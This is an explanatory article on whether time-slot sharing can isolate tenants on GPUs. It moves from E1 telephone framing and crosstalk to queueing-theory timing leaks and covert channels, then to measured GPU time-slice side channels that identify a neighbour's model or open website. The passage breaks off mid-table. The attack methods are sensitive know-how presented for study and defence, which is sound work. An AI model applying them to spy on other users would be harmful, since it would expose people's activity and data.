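# Time-slot sharing of AI hardware: can tenants take turns on one machine without leaking information?

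## How do fixed time slots keep streams apart, and what counts as a leak?

Time-division multiplexing (TDM) carries many independent streams over one line. Each stream gets a short time slot, and the slots repeat in a fixed order. Telegraph engineers used TDM in the late nineteenth century. Telephone companies adopted it in the 1960s, once they had begun to send speech as numbers rather than as a continuous electrical wave. When the streams come from independent senders, such as mobile phones taking turns on one radio frequency, engineers call it time-division multiple access (TDMA).

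AI services have a similar sharing problem. They run on graphics processing units (GPUs), expensive chips that do many simple calculations at once, and one customer alone often leaves such a chip idle for part of the day. A cloud company wastes less if it puts several customers, called tenants, on one machine. Tenants may be competitors, one of them may be malicious, and none has any reason to trust the others. If fixed slots kept telephone callers apart, they might keep tenants apart too. That depends on what exactly separated the callers and on what counts as a leak.

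### The E1 frame

The usual textbook case is E1, the digital telephone line that most countries outside the United States, Canada and Japan adopted. ITU-T's *Synchronous frame structures used at 1544, 6312, 2048, 8448 and 44 736* (1998), a standard from the United Nations' telecommunication agency, sets the length of the E1 frame at 256 bits and its rate at 8,000 frames a second. A frame is one full cycle of slots. The 256 bits make 32 slots of 8 bits each, and the rest is arithmetic:

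- The whole line carries 256 × 8,000 = 2,048,000 bits a second, or 2.048 Mbit/s.
- One slot carries 8 × 8,000 = 64,000 bits a second, or 64 kbit/s.
- A frame lasts 1/8,000 of a second, which is 125 microseconds, and a slot lasts 125/32, or about 3.9 microseconds.

These numbers suit speech because telephone equipment measures the sound wave of a call 8,000 times a second and writes each measurement as an 8-bit number, so a frame has room for exactly one measurement from each call. Slot 0 is reserved for managing the link, and slot 16 often carries the signals that set up and end calls, which leaves 30 slots for the calls themselves.

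Suppose Ana's call has slot 5 and Ben's has slot 6. At the far end, a switch connects Ana's listener to the line for 3.9 microseconds, then Ben's listener for the next 3.9, and so on through the cycle. Only their position in the cycle identifies the eight bits in slot 5 as Ana's. This saves the bits that addresses would take up, but both ends have to count slots from the same starting point.

### Finding the start of the frame

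The bits arrive as one unbroken stream, so the receiver needs a known pattern to find its place. In every second frame, the last seven bits of slot 0 are always 0011011, and a receiver that has lost its place searches for this pattern. Any seven random bits will match it about once in 128 tries, so a long stream will contain many false matches.

CCITT's *Frame alignment and cyclic redundancy check (CRC) procedures* (1991), from the committee that later became ITU-T, therefore requires three observations in a row: the pattern, its absence one frame later, and the pattern again one frame after that. For the middle observation, the receiver checks only the second bit of slot 0. This bit is always 1 in frames without the pattern and 0 in the pattern, so a correct frame of one kind can't be mistaken for the other. Once aligned, the receiver keeps checking and treats alignment as lost after three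 wrong patterns in a row, since a single wrong one may just mean that noise flipped a bit.

While the count is off, bits go to the wrong people. If the receiver starts counting eight bits too late, Ana's listener gets slot 6, which is Ben's. If it starts three bits too late, Ana's listener gets five bits of Ana and three of Ben, which sounds like noise. The patterns come 250 microseconds apart, so three wrong ones normally arrive within 750 microseconds. In that time each listener receives about six samples from another call. The listener hears only a click and learns nothing from it, but the samples are still someone else's speech.

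CCITT also considered a case that could last longer, in which a customer sending data instead of speech imitates the alignment pattern and the receiver locks on to the imitation. The remedy is a checksum. For each block of eight frames (2,048 bits), the sending equipment computes four check bits and transmits them with the next block. The receiver repeats the computation and compares the results. A customer controls only one slot in the frame, so they can't make the check bits come out right for a false starting point.

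When a receiver is misaligned, the four check bits will still match by chance about one time in sixteen, so about 937 of the thousand blocks that arrive each second should fail. CCITT's preferred threshold for false alignment is 915 failures in a thousand, and it says the receiver should detect false alignment within a second with a probability above 0.99. A quicker test uses a marker pattern sent with the check bits. If the receiver can't find that pattern within 8 milliseconds, it goes back to searching for alignment.

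In one variant, telephone engineers accepted a greater risk of misdelivered calls to spare every caller an interruption. Where the equipment at the far end may be too old to send checksums, the receiver lets calls through on the first starting point it finds and keeps looking for a better one for up to 400 milliseconds. If it has locked on to an imitation, it misdelivers calls during that time.

### What happens when clocks drift

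Even when both ends are aligned on where the frame starts, their clocks can run at different rates. An exchange writes incoming bits into a small store called a buffer at the sender's rate and reads them out at its own clock's rate. The buffer gradually fills if the sender's clock is slightly fast and empties if it is slow. Eventually the exchange has to drop or repeat some bits, which engineers call a slip.

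A slip's effect on callers' privacy depends on how many bits are lost or repeated. O'Reilly's *Slips* explains that in a controlled slip on T1, the American line with 24 slots, the equipment drops or repeats one complete frame and the path keeps working. Each call loses or repeats a single sample, and every later sample still arrives in its own slot. Lost data cannot be recovered, which is part of the definition of *controlled slip* (1993) in Electropedia, the international electrotechnical dictionary. An uncontrolled slip removes or adds some other number of bits. This moves the frame boundary, so callers' bits go to the wrong listeners until the receiver finds the boundary again.

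Controlled slips should be rare. ITU-T's *Controlled slip rate objectives on an international digital connection* (1988) gives one in 70 days as the theoretical maximum for a link between two exchanges with independent clocks of standard accuracy. Each slip corrects 125 microseconds of drift, so this corresponds to two clocks whose rates differ by about two parts in a hundred billion. A long international connection with twelve such links could slip once in 5.8 days. ITU-T adds that practical rates may be significantly higher because of factors such as temperature changes, network rearrangements and human error.

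Drift therefore costs the callers a little data but none of their privacy, as long as the equipment always gives up whole frames.

### The two properties that separate the streams

Assume from here on that both ends count correctly. Two further facts then keep Ana's call and Ben's apart.

The schedule does not depend on the traffic. Ben's slot, slot 6, comes round every 125 microseconds whether Ana is shouting, silent or has hung up. If Ana says nothing, her slot, slot 5, still goes by, filled with bits that stand for silence. Ben's listener receives the same bits at the same moments whatever Ana does, and so can't tell from Ben's slot what she is doing.

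Many data networks give up this property because fixed slots waste capacity. They use statistical multiplexing, which gives a slot that one sender doesn't need to another who does. Suppose four senders share a line, and each uses as much capacity as they can get when active. With fixed slots, Ben always has a quarter of the line. With statistical multiplexing, he has all of it while the others are quiet, half when Ana starts, and a third when another sender joins. Ben never sees Ana's data, but he can estimate how many others are active from the speed of his own transfers. Scheduling theorists have studied how far a shared line can avoid both the waste and the leak.

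An ideal line also retains nothing from the previous slot. When Ana's 3.9 microseconds end and Ben's slot begins, the line is in the same state as if Ana had sent nothing.

### Crosstalk: when the line remembers

Real lines fall short of this ideal, which was a serious problem for early designs. Bennett (1941), in *Time Division Multiplex Systems*, analysed the problem for analogue telephony, in which the line carries the speech wave itself rather than numbers that describe it. Synchronised switches at the two ends connect each caller to the line in turn. The slots don't overlap where the signal enters the line. But no line passes all frequencies equally well, so a sharp pulse comes out rounded, with a tail that runs into the next caller's slot. Ben's listener then hears Ana faintly, an effect called crosstalk.

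Bennett calculated the crosstalk between neighbouring channels in a ten-channel system. If callers used their whole slots, the line needed ten times the theoretical minimum bandwidth to keep crosstalk 40 decibels below the wanted signal, or a hundredth of its amplitude. He found this uneconomical compared with other ways of sharing a line. Leaving half of every slot unused reduced the crosstalk between neighbours to the level that full slots gave between channels two places apart.

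There was also a cleverer way out. Switching a signal on and off splits it into components at several frequencies. If the contacts are very short, these components have nearly equal strength. Suppose the line passes exactly n of them and blocks the rest. For two channels d places apart in a system of N channels, Bennett's ratio of leaked signal to wanted signal is then

sin(nπd/N) / (n · sin(πd/N)).

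Now let n equal N, where N is odd. The top of the fraction becomes sin(πd), which is zero for every whole number d, and the bottom is not zero for any d from 1 to N − 1. So crosstalk disappears at the minimum bandwidth. The tails still exist, but they pass through zero at the moments when the other listeners connect.

That result holds only for a perfect line. Bennett worked through a five-channel example in which the line's gain was off by at most 1 decibel, and its phase by at most four degrees, at any of the frequencies involved. Crosstalk was 25 decibels below the wanted signal, or about an eighteenth of its amplitude. The cancellation therefore needs a much more accurate line than the formula might suggest.

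Leakage between slots is easier to prevent on digital lines such as E1, because repeaters detect whether each bit contains a pulse and, if it does, send a fresh one. A faint tail from slot 5 disappears at the first repeater unless it is strong enough to flip a bit in slot 6. Traces of one slot can therefore be kept out of the next either by leaving a gap in which they die away or by actively restoring a clean state before the next slot is read.

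### Slots are not encryption

Unlike Ben, who has access only to his own slot, someone who taps the line can pick out any call. They can find the frames using the alignment pattern, which has to be public so that receivers from different makers can all find it. The signals in slot 16 also show when calls begin and end. Encryption would hide Ana's words, but not the fact that a call was taking place.

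Even perfect time slots would protect tenants only from one another. The operator of the shared GPU would still have access to their data, just as the staff of a telephone exchange have access to calls, so a tenant who distrusts the cloud company needs some other protection.

### What a GPU does with a language model

The second property, no memory between slots, is much harder to achieve on a GPU than on a telephone line, because a GPU has to store bits while it computes with them and a telephone line only passes them along.

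A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU. (In operating systems, the word means the core of the system.) A kernel usually performs one operation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, and the GPU spreads the work over many small processors. To run a language model, a server launches a long series of kernels. When several programs take turns on a GPU, each turn is called a time slice. Unlike a TDM slot, a time slice can end early.

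The processors use two kinds of memory. On-chip memory is small and fast. It includes working space inside each processor and caches, which hold copies of recently used data so that the next access is quicker. Main GPU memory sits in separate chips next to the processor. It is slower but holds tens or hundreds of gigabytes. The server keeps the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, in this main memory.

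A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The GPU handles each request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the customer's prompt, many tokens at once. In decode, it generates the reply one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. To avoid reprocessing that text at every step, the server stores intermediate results for each token in the KV cache. "KV" stands for "keys" and "values", the two sets of numbers the model uses to relate a new token to earlier ones. The cache grows with the conversation, and its contents come directly from the customer's text.

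The comparison with telephony is weaker here because every caller on an E1 line sends eight bits in each frame, while an AI tenant's jobs vary widely in size. A long prompt takes more prefill work than a short one, a long reply takes more decode steps, and a larger model takes longer over each step. The time a job takes therefore carries information about the tenant's data, unlike the time taken to send a speech sample.

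### What counts as a leak

In computer security, a side channel is an unintended route by which a victim's normal activity reveals information. Ben uses one when he guesses about Ana from the speed of his own transfers. Ana isn't trying to tell him anything, and she probably doesn't know that he can find out.

A covert channel is an unintended route that a sender uses on purpose. Suppose a company forbids a program with access to its secrets from communicating with the outside, but the program shares a line or a chip with an accomplice. The program can make itself busy to send a 1 and idle to send a 0, and the accomplice can read the message from the delays. A side channel, through which a victim leaks information unintentionally, often relies on the same physical effect. But the sender in a covert channel cooperates, and can make its signal as strong and regular as the receiver likes. A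 fast covert channel therefore proves that the hardware carries information between tenants, but not that a victim doing ordinary work gives away anything useful.

The strict standard for separation is noninterference, which requires that nothing one tenant observes depends on another tenant's secrets. If Ben's own actions stay the same, he must see the same results at the same times whatever Ana's secret is. Where chance plays a part, each possible combination of results and times must have the same probability whatever the secret is. A system that gave Ben identical answers but returned them later whenever Ana was busy would fail this standard if Ana's activity is among the secrets.

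Because of that last condition, a claim that a system has no leaks is incomplete without a statement of what is secret. An ideal E1 line passes the test even if everything about Ana's call is secret, including whether there is one. The line with statistical multiplexing fails if her activity is secret. If only her words are secret, it can pass only if the timing of her transmissions doesn't depend on them, but in ordinary speech the timing does.

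Most real systems fall short of noninterference. For yes-or-no questions, a common measure of how far they fall short is the attacker's advantage, which is the probability that the attacker answers "yes" when the answer is yes, minus the probability that he answers "yes" when it is no. The advantage is 0 if he guesses blindly and 1 if he is always right. Say Ben wants to know whether Ana is running a particular model. If he answers "yes" in 90% of the cases where she is and in 20% of those where she isn't, his advantage is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

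High accuracy in an attack means little unless one also knows how often the attacker would be right without observing anything. If Ana runs that model in only one hour out of a hundred, Ben can say "no" every time and be right 99% of the time. His advantage would correctly be 0 − 0 = 0.

Finally, leaks differ in what they reveal. The most serious leaks reveal content, meaning the words of a call or the text of a prompt and its reply. Misaligned frames and analogue crosstalk both leaked content, though only in fragments. A less serious leak reveals the identity of the workload, which might be whether a telephone line is carrying a fax or a conversation, or which model a tenant is running on a GPU. The least serious leak reveals only activity, meaning that someone is using the system and when. Many customers don't need to keep their activity secret, though a trading firm might not want its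 competitors to know when its machines start work.

These categories overlap. A fax machine transmits steadily until the page is sent, while a conversation comes in bursts with pauses between them. A neighbour who knows only when the line is busy and when it is idle can often tell which of the two it is, if the record is detailed enough.

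## Why do unused slots have to stay empty?

On an E1 line, Ana's slot passes whether or not she has anything to say. A company that rents out a server would rather let Ben use the slots Ana doesn't need. Scheduling theorists call a scheduler work-conserving if it never idles while work is waiting. Mainstream language-model servers use work-conserving schedulers, according to *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026).

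Such schedulers leak in the same way as statistical multiplexing. If Ana and Ben both send a job in the same slot, one job has to wait, and its owner learns that the other customer is active. The company could always put Ben's jobs first, which would hide Ana's activity from him, but it doesn't know which of its customers is the spy. If it tossed a coin each time instead, Ben's job would wait half the time when Ana had also sent one and never when she hadn't, so a single delay would tell him that she was active.

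How much Ben can learn depends on the scheduling rule, and so does the price of stopping him.

### One server and two users

*Mitigating Timing Side Channel in Shared Schedulers* (Kadloor, Kiyavash and Venkitasubramaniam, 2013) models the shared machine as a single queue whose server does one unit of work per slot. Ana's jobs take one slot each and arrive at random, independently of one another, at a fixed average rate (a Poisson process). Ben chooses when to send his jobs and how large to make them, as long as he doesn't overload the server. He can't see Ana's jobs, but he knows when his own enter and leave the queue, the scheduling rule, and Ana's average rate.

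Poisson arrivals make Ana hard to predict. If she sent a job in every fifth slot, Ben could soon guess her pattern without any help from the scheduler, and the model would be of little use for studying what the scheduler leaks.

Ben divides time into periods of c slots and estimates how many jobs Ana sent in each. Kadloor and his co-authors measure her privacy by the mean squared error of his estimates, which is the average of (true number − estimate)². A high error means good privacy. They assume that Ben sends his jobs in the most revealing pattern and makes the best possible use of the delays.

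Ben's error has a limit because he can always ignore his delays and guess Ana's average. If Ana sends an average of a jobs per slot, she sends an average of a·c per period. For a Poisson process, the variance of the number of jobs equals its mean, so this guess has a mean squared error of a·c. With a = 0.2 and c = 2, Ben guesses 0.4 jobs every time and his mean squared error is 0.4. If a scheduler keeps his error at this level, Ben learns nothing from his delays.

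### Zero error and maximal error

Under first-come-first-served scheduling, Ben's error is zero. Each of his jobs is delayed by its own size plus the work ahead of it in the queue. If his previous job is still in the queue when he sends the next, any work between the two must be Ana's, and Ben can calculate exactly how much there was from the gap between their completion times.

If the queue has emptied in the meantime, the delay shows only the unfinished part of Ana's work. But her jobs are all one slot long, so Ben can round up to the right number of jobs if he looks at least once per slot. His own jobs can be as small as he likes, so he needs hardly any of the server's capacity. The company could require a minimum job size or limit how often customers send jobs, but Kadloor and his co-authors point out that such limits add delay or waste capacity.

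*An Information Theoretic Study of Timing Side Channels in Two-user Schedulers* (Gong, Kiyavash and Venkitasubramaniam, 2013) describes the effect in a home broadband router that handles packets in order of arrival. An outsider's test messages to Ana's home took longer whenever her computer was downloading a lot of data, and the delays closely followed the pattern of her downloads. An attacker may be able to tell from these delays which web page she is visiting.

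Faster equipment makes the delays shorter and harder to measure. In *Packet scheduling with optional client privacy*, Beams, Kannan and Angel (2021) reproduced the leak on a home Wi-Fi router. On a fast data-centre switch, the attack took more effort, but some information still leaked.

Now suppose the server uses TDMA, with odd slots for Ana and even slots for Ben. If Ana has no job waiting, the server idles in her slot. Ben's delays depend only on his own jobs and the position of his slots, so he can work them out in advance. His best guess is still Ana's average, and his error stays at a·c, the highest possible value. This scheduler satisfies noninterference even if Ana's activity is secret, as the ideal E1 line does.

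### Measuring the leak in bits

Assuming that Ben can send tiny jobs favors him, because many real systems set a minimum size for a job or packet. Gong and Kiyavash (2014), in *Quantifying the Information Leakage in Timing Side Channels in Deterministic Work-Conserving Schedulers*, asked whether Ana is safer if Ben's jobs have to be as large as hers. In their model, every job takes one slot and each user sends at most one job per slot. Ana sends a job with probability p in each slot, independently of the other slots, and Ben tries to find out exactly which slots she sent jobs in.

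They measure the leak as mutual information, which is Ben's uncertainty about Ana's pattern before he sees his delays minus his uncertainty afterwards. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of one toss of a fair coin. For a single slot, the uncertainty beforehand is

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p).

If Ana sends a job in one slot out of ten, H(p) is 0.47 bits per slot. Gong and Kiyavash divide the mutual information per slot by H(p). The ratio is 0 if Ben learns nothing and 1 if he learns Ana's whole pattern.

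For TDMA the ratio is 0.

Longest-queue-first, a rule related to those in some network switches, is at the other extreme. It serves whichever user has more jobs waiting, and the ratio is 1 however much traffic Ana sends. If Ben always has exactly one job waiting and ties go to Ana, each job she sends holds him up by one slot and nothing else holds him up, so the size limit gives her no protection.

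First-come-first-served scheduling hides a little of Ana's activity from Ben. He learns how many jobs she sent between two of his own but not which slots they were in, and he can't send a job in every slot without overloading the server. Suppose Ana uses half of the slots, at random. Ben can then use at most every second slot, and learns whether she sent zero, one or two jobs in each pair of slots. These outcomes have probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so each count gives him 1.5 bits of information. The full pattern for two slots contains 2 bits, so Ben learns 75% of the information in it.

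When Ana sends less, Ben can look more often. As her traffic approaches zero, the ratio approaches 1. The same happens under round robin, in which users take turns but the server skips anyone who has nothing waiting. Light traffic was normal when Gong and Kiyavash wrote. They cite average server utilisation of 5% to 20% in data centres. Busy AI servers may have much higher utilisation.

### Giving away only the idle slots

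With light traffic, TDMA leaks half of Ana's pattern if it gives a slot to the other user when the slot's owner has nothing to run. Gong and Kiyavash call this variant work-conserving TDMA, because it keeps the fixed slots but uses ones that would otherwise sit empty.

Ben can tell whether Ana was active in the slots that belong to her, which are half of the total, because his job runs there only if she has none waiting. He has to guess about his own slots, where his job runs whatever she does.

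Gong and Kiyavash proved that at very low traffic no deterministic work-conserving scheduler can do better. (A scheduler is deterministic if the same arrivals always lead to the same departures.) When the queue is empty and Ana and Ben both send a job, the scheduler has to put one of them first. It can't tell which of them is the spy, so Gong and Kiyavash assume the worst case, in which Ana has priority in at least half of the slots. In those slots, Ben's delay shows him whether Ana sent a job. At higher traffic the queue is empty less often and the guaranteed leak is smaller, but a particular scheduler may leak far more than this minimum.

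*A Covert Queueing Channel in Round Robin Schedulers* (Ghassami, Yekkehkhany and Kiyavash, 2017) cites a proof that round robin is the most private work-conserving scheduler. In that proof, Ben can send jobs of any size, however small, whereas Gong and Kiyavash assume all jobs are the same size. The best way to share idle slots therefore depends on what jobs the attacker can send.

Gong and Kiyavash left open how much a scheduler could gain by serving jobs in a partly random order or by sometimes idling. Randomness alone won't eliminate the leak. In *Scheduling with privacy constraints*, Kadloor, Kiyavash and Venkitasubramaniam (2012) found that no scheduler offers maximum privacy without idling, so none can be best for both privacy and delay.

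### When the sender cooperates

The leak is also large enough for a covert channel, in which a program with access to Ana's secrets passes them to Ben through a round-robin scheduler. The channel's capacity is the highest rate at which the program can do this with a negligible risk of error. Gong and Kiyavash cite a 1989 result by J. K. Millen, who found a capacity of log₂((1 + √5)/2), or about 0.69 bits per slot.

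The square root of five comes from a simple count. In the scheme that Ghassami and colleagues analyse, Ben always has a job waiting. If the sender stays idle, Ben's next job follows directly, which he reads as a 0. If the sender submits a job, Ben has to wait for it, which he reads as a 1. A 0 therefore takes one slot and a 1 takes two. Let N(n) be the number of different messages that fit into n slots. Each message begins either with a 0, which leaves n − 1 slots, or with a 1, which leaves n − 2, so

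N(n) = N(n − 1) + N(n − 2).

This is the rule for the Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about 1.618 at each step. The base-2 logarithm of that factor is about 0.694, so each slot adds about 0.694 bits.

Ghassami and Kiyavash (2017) studied the same problem for first-come-first-served scheduling in *A Covert Queueing Channel in FCFS Schedulers*, where the rate can reach 0.81 bits per slot. If a slot lasted a millisecond, the round-robin channel could carry 694 bits a second, enough to send a 256-bit encryption key in less than half a second. These figures assume that nobody else uses the server and that no jobs get lost. Under TDMA the rate is zero, because nothing the sender does changes Ben's delays.

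### What the empty slots cost

TDMA loses capacity. A first-come-first-served server can handle any mix of users whose total demand is below one job per slot, but under TDMA with M users and equal shares, each user has to stay below 1/M jobs per slot. A customer who needs 60% of a machine can't run on half of it, even if the customer with the other half uses none of it.

It also makes jobs wait. Kadloor and his co-authors give the mean delay from the arrival of a job to its completion, measured in slots. Let λ be the total load, meaning the average number of jobs that arrive per slot from all users together, and let λᵢ be the part that comes from user i. All users send Poisson traffic and all jobs take one slot. Then

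first-come-first-served: D = 1 + λ / (2(1 − λ))

TDMA: D = 1 + M/2 + Σᵢ (λᵢ/λ) · λᵢM² / (2(1 − λᵢM)).

In both formulas, the 1 is the time the job itself takes. For TDMA, M/2 is the average wait until the user's next slot, and the sum is the wait behind the same user's earlier jobs, averaged over all jobs. If all users send the same amount, the TDMA formula simplifies to 1 + M / (2(1 − λ)).

At a total load of 0.4, the average delay under first-come-first-served is 1 + 0.4/1.2, or 1.33 slots, however many users there are. Under TDMA, it is 1 + 2/1.2, or 2.67 slots, with two equal users and 1 + 10/1.2, or 9.33 slots, with ten, although the server has the same amount of work to do.

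Excluding the slot for the job itself, the wait is M/λ times as long under TDMA, which is 5 times as long for the two users and 25 times for the ten. The ratio is highest when the machine is nearly idle, because a job that could have started at once has to wait for its slot while the server does nothing. These delays are for small, equal jobs in an ideal queue, so they don't predict how much strict slots would slow down a language-model service.

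### Two compromises

Kadloor and his co-authors proposed two rules that recover some of the lost performance by allowing a limited leak. Both remain stable for any total load below 1, even if one user sends nearly all of it.

Accumulate-and-serve collects jobs for a period of T slots. The server then runs all of one user's waiting jobs, then all of the next user's. If it finishes early, it idles until the period ends. Ben can learn at most how many jobs Ana sent in the whole period, because grouping the jobs by user hides the order in which they arrived.

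This gives a bound on how well he can do. Suppose Ben somehow knows that Ana sent b jobs in a period of T slots and wants to know how many fell into a shorter stretch of c slots. Each job falls there with probability c/T, independently of the others. The number therefore has a variance of b · (c/T) · (1 − c/T). On average b is a·T, so Ben's mean squared error is at least

a·c · (1 − c/T).

If T is five times c, the error is at least 80% of the maximum, whatever Ben does. This lower bound falls to zero once c reaches T, so accumulate-and-serve hides the fine detail of Ana's activity but isn't guaranteed to hide slower changes, such as whether she works mostly at night.

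Proportional TDMA reserves slots as TDMA does, but adjusts each user's share to demand. Every L slots, the scheduler works out how much each user has been sending. It then assigns each of the next L slots at random, with probabilities proportional to these amounts. An assigned slot still stays empty if its owner has nothing to run. The privacy bound is the same as before with L in place of T, or a·c · (1 − c/L).

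Both rules protect privacy, but they have different drawbacks. A longer collection period T delays every job. A longer adaptation period L has no long-run drawback if demand is steady, since the shares settle at the right values and stay there. But a user who suddenly arrives with a lot of work may have to wait until the next adjustment, and someone who needs the machine only briefly may be gone before then.

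The delay formulas give these mean delays, in slots. For accumulate-and-serve with T = 10, the mean is given as a range because Kadloor and his co-authors only put an upper bound on the work left over from earlier periods.

| Rule | Two users, 0.2 each | Ten users, 0.04 each | Two users, 0.2 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-come-first-served | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.93 |
| TDMA | 2.67 | 9.33 | 8.44 |
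| Proportional TDMA | 3.50 | 16.83 | 5.29 |
| Accumulate-and-serve, T = 10 | 8 to 10 | 8 to 10 | 9.3 to 11.8 |

Proportional TDMA is faster than ordinary TDMA only when demand is uneven. With equal users it is slower, because randomly assigned slots sometimes leave long gaps that a fixed cycle avoids. Accumulate-and-serve is slow for two users, but its delay depends on the total load, not the number of users. With a hundred equal users and a load of 0.4, the delay would be about 84 slots under ordinary TDMA and at most 10 under accumulate-and-serve.

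Gong, Kiyavash and Venkitasubramaniam reached a similar conclusion about accumulate-and-serve using a different measure, the uncertainty that remains after Ben's observations. They found that full privacy was possible, but only with large delays.

Beams and colleagues later found a way to use some of the spare capacity without weakening protection for customers who want privacy. Each customer chooses whether to be private. Non-private customers always go first, under an ordinary work-conserving rule. When none of them has work waiting, the scheduler picks a private customer at random, without checking whether that customer has work. If the customer has none, the slot stays empty or carries a dummy packet.

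The scheme works because it protects in only one direction. A private customer can see the effects of other customers' traffic, but no one else can see the effects of the private customer's traffic. The customers who want privacy bear the burden of it, and their unused slots still have to stay empty.

### What the queueing model leaves out

The theorems about leakage assume exactly two users. If ten share a server, Ben's delays reflect the combined activity of the other nine, so he may struggle to pick out Ana's part. But several of those nine accounts could be his. Beams and colleagues allow for this by assuming that the attacker controls every customer but one. A scheduler is private by their definition only if such an attacker can't do better than chance at telling apart any two arrival patterns of the remaining customer.

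Ordinary TDMA passes this test. Beams and colleagues say that proportional TDMA does too, which is true if the shares are fixed in advance, for example by what each customer has paid for. But if the shares follow measured demand, as Kadloor and his co-authors proposed, proportional TDMA fails because Ben's share shrinks when Ana sends more.

The model also leaves out what the jobs contain. In the model, Ana's jobs are all alike, so her only secret is when she sends them. On an AI server, the length of a job depends on the customer's text. Even a fixed cycle would leak if one of Ana's jobs could overrun its slot and delay the start of Ben's, or if her slot could end early when she had little to do, as a time slice on a GPU can.

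Finally, the server in the model keeps no state between jobs, so if Ben's job needs one slot of work, it takes exactly one slot, no matter who used the server before him. On a real processor, Ana's job may push Ben's data out of a cache. His next job then runs more slowly within his own slot, and he can notice this even if every slot begins and ends on time.

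## What does GPU time-slicing let a neighbour measure?

By default, an NVIDIA GPU divides its time among programs by round robin. In the queueing model, Ana's jobs were all alike, so Ben could learn only the times at which she sent them. On a GPU, turns differ in length, so Ben can also learn how long Ana's work ran.

### How the GPU takes turns

The driver, the software through which programs use the GPU, collects each program's kernels in a group and puts the groups on a run list. A hardware scheduler on the GPU cycles through this list, letting one program at a time use the compute engine, the part of the chip that runs kernels.

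*Berth* (Khodabandehlou, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a turn can end. If a program still has work when its time slice expires, the scheduler stops it, even in the middle of a kernel, and moves on to the next program that has work. If a program runs out of work sooner, the scheduler moves on at once.

In a test on a data-centre GPU, one program ran multiplications that took 61 milliseconds each, while a second occasionally submitted a tiny kernel that took 0.05 milliseconds alone. Alongside the first program, the tiny kernel took 0.27 milliseconds at the median and 2.26 at worst. The worst case is one full slice of about 2 milliseconds plus about 0.2 for the switch. When the first program ran 1-millisecond kernels with pauses between them, the worst case fell to 1.23 milliseconds, because the scheduler switched at the first pause instead of waiting for the slice to expire.

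These turns resemble a TDM frame in that only one program computes at a time, just as only one call occupies the line. Otherwise the two have little in common:

| | E1 frame | Default time-slicing on an NVIDIA GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a turn | Always 3.9 microseconds | Up to about 2 milliseconds, less if the work runs out |
| A turn its owner doesn't need | Passes empty | Goes to the next program with work |
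| Time until the same user's next turn | Always 125 microseconds | Depends on how many others have work, and how much |
| Changeover | Part of the fixed schedule | About 0.2 milliseconds |

Ben waits about 6.6 milliseconds between his turns when three neighbours are all busy, and not at all when all three are idle. The GPU therefore lacks the first property that kept telephone callers apart, a schedule that doesn't depend on the traffic.

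Longer slices don't restore it, because they raise only the upper limit on a turn, which still ends early if its owner runs out of work. NVIDIA lets administrators choose among four slice lengths for the whole GPU, and with the two longest, the tiny kernel took up to 34 and 43 milliseconds.

### How a neighbour's work shows up in one's own delays

Suppose Ben runs a job that is too long for one slice. The GPU stops it, runs Ana's work and then resumes it, so the time from the job's start to its end includes Ana's turn. Ben knows how long the job takes on its own, so he can work out how long her turn lasted.

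Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, built a side channel on this effect. On an RTX 3080, a graphics card for home computers, half a millisecond of a neighbour's work added about 0.7 milliseconds to the observer's time. The extra 0.2 milliseconds was overhead, about as long as a switch takes on the data-centre GPU. The upper limit was also the same, about 2 milliseconds, on all three generations of cards they tested.

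Most earlier side channels on GPUs depended on two programs competing for the same cache or memory. Here the observing program needs almost none of the GPU's resources, so dividing up the caches would not stop it.

The measurement is less exact when one of Ana's kernels runs for longer than a slice, because the GPU splits the kernel into a full slice and a remainder, and Ben may measure either part. Whether or not a kernel is split, Ben can learn little from a single reading, so he needs to look for a pattern in a long series of them.

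### Which model is the neighbour training?

Training a neural network produces a repeating pattern because the GPU runs the same sequence of kernels for every batch of training examples. The sequence depends on the network's design. More layers add kernels to each batch, and wider layers make kernels run longer. Kim and colleagues could see the difference between VGG-11 and VGG-13, two image-recognition networks that differ by two layers, in the recorded slice lengths.

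They recorded 20 well-known image-recognition networks during training and taught a small neural network to tell the recordings apart. They then tested this classifier on new recordings, each covering one pass through 4,000 training images.

Averaged over the three cards, the classifier had a precision of 94.3%, a recall of 94.5% and an F1 score of 94.4%. Precision is the share of the classifier's answers that were right, and recall is the share of a given model's recordings that it recognised. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. Guessing among 20 equally common models would be right 5% of the time.

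The result also gives Ben's advantage in telling whether Ana is training one particular model from the list. He answers "yes" 94.5% of the time when she is. His wrong answers are spread over the other 19 models, so he answers "yes" about 0.3% of the time when she isn't. His average advantage is therefore about 0.94.

When Kim and colleagues tested the classifier with the images they had used to train it, the F1 score was 94.8%. With different images it was 94.0%, so the slice lengths depend mainly on the model and hardly at all on the images. The leak reveals which workload is running, but the experiment provides no evidence that it reveals the training data or the weights.

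### Which website is open?

Web browsers also use the GPU to draw pages. Kim and colleagues recorded visits to 200 popular websites in Chrome and again trained a classifier. Its first guess was right 92.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. With the default scheduler, the correct site was among its first three guesses 96.8% of the time.

Some of the patterns are easy to interpret. Google's home page produced a short burst of work, then a regular pulse from the blinking text cursor. Microsoft's page produced two later bursts as two images loaded, and TikTok's kept the GPU busy throughout because a video was playing.

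Half of these recordings came from a GPU with NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) switched on. MPS lets several computing programs run kernels at the same time on different parts of the chip. These programs don't take turns, and Kim and colleagues found that a neighbouring computing job's slices disappeared from the measurements. But graphics programs can't join MPS, so the browser still had to take turns with the programs that had joined. The classifier did slightly better with MPS (93.6%) than without it (92.1%).

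MPS can therefore hide one job's turns from another, but only by letting the two interfere in other ways. Khodabandehlou and colleagues ran an image-recognition service next to a training job and counted how many requests finished within 15 milliseconds. When the service had the GPU to itself, 97.3% did, compared with 64.9% under default time-slicing and none under MPS, even when the service had higher priority. A tenant whose requests slow down that much can easily tell that a neighbour is busy.

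### Background load and other limits

So far there was one victim and one observer. On a busier GPU, other programs' turns also lengthen the observer's delays. Kim and colleagues repeated the model test on an RTX 4090 with one, two or three copies of an unrelated program in the background:

| Background load | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 95.8% |
| Same in training recordings and attack | 85.9% |
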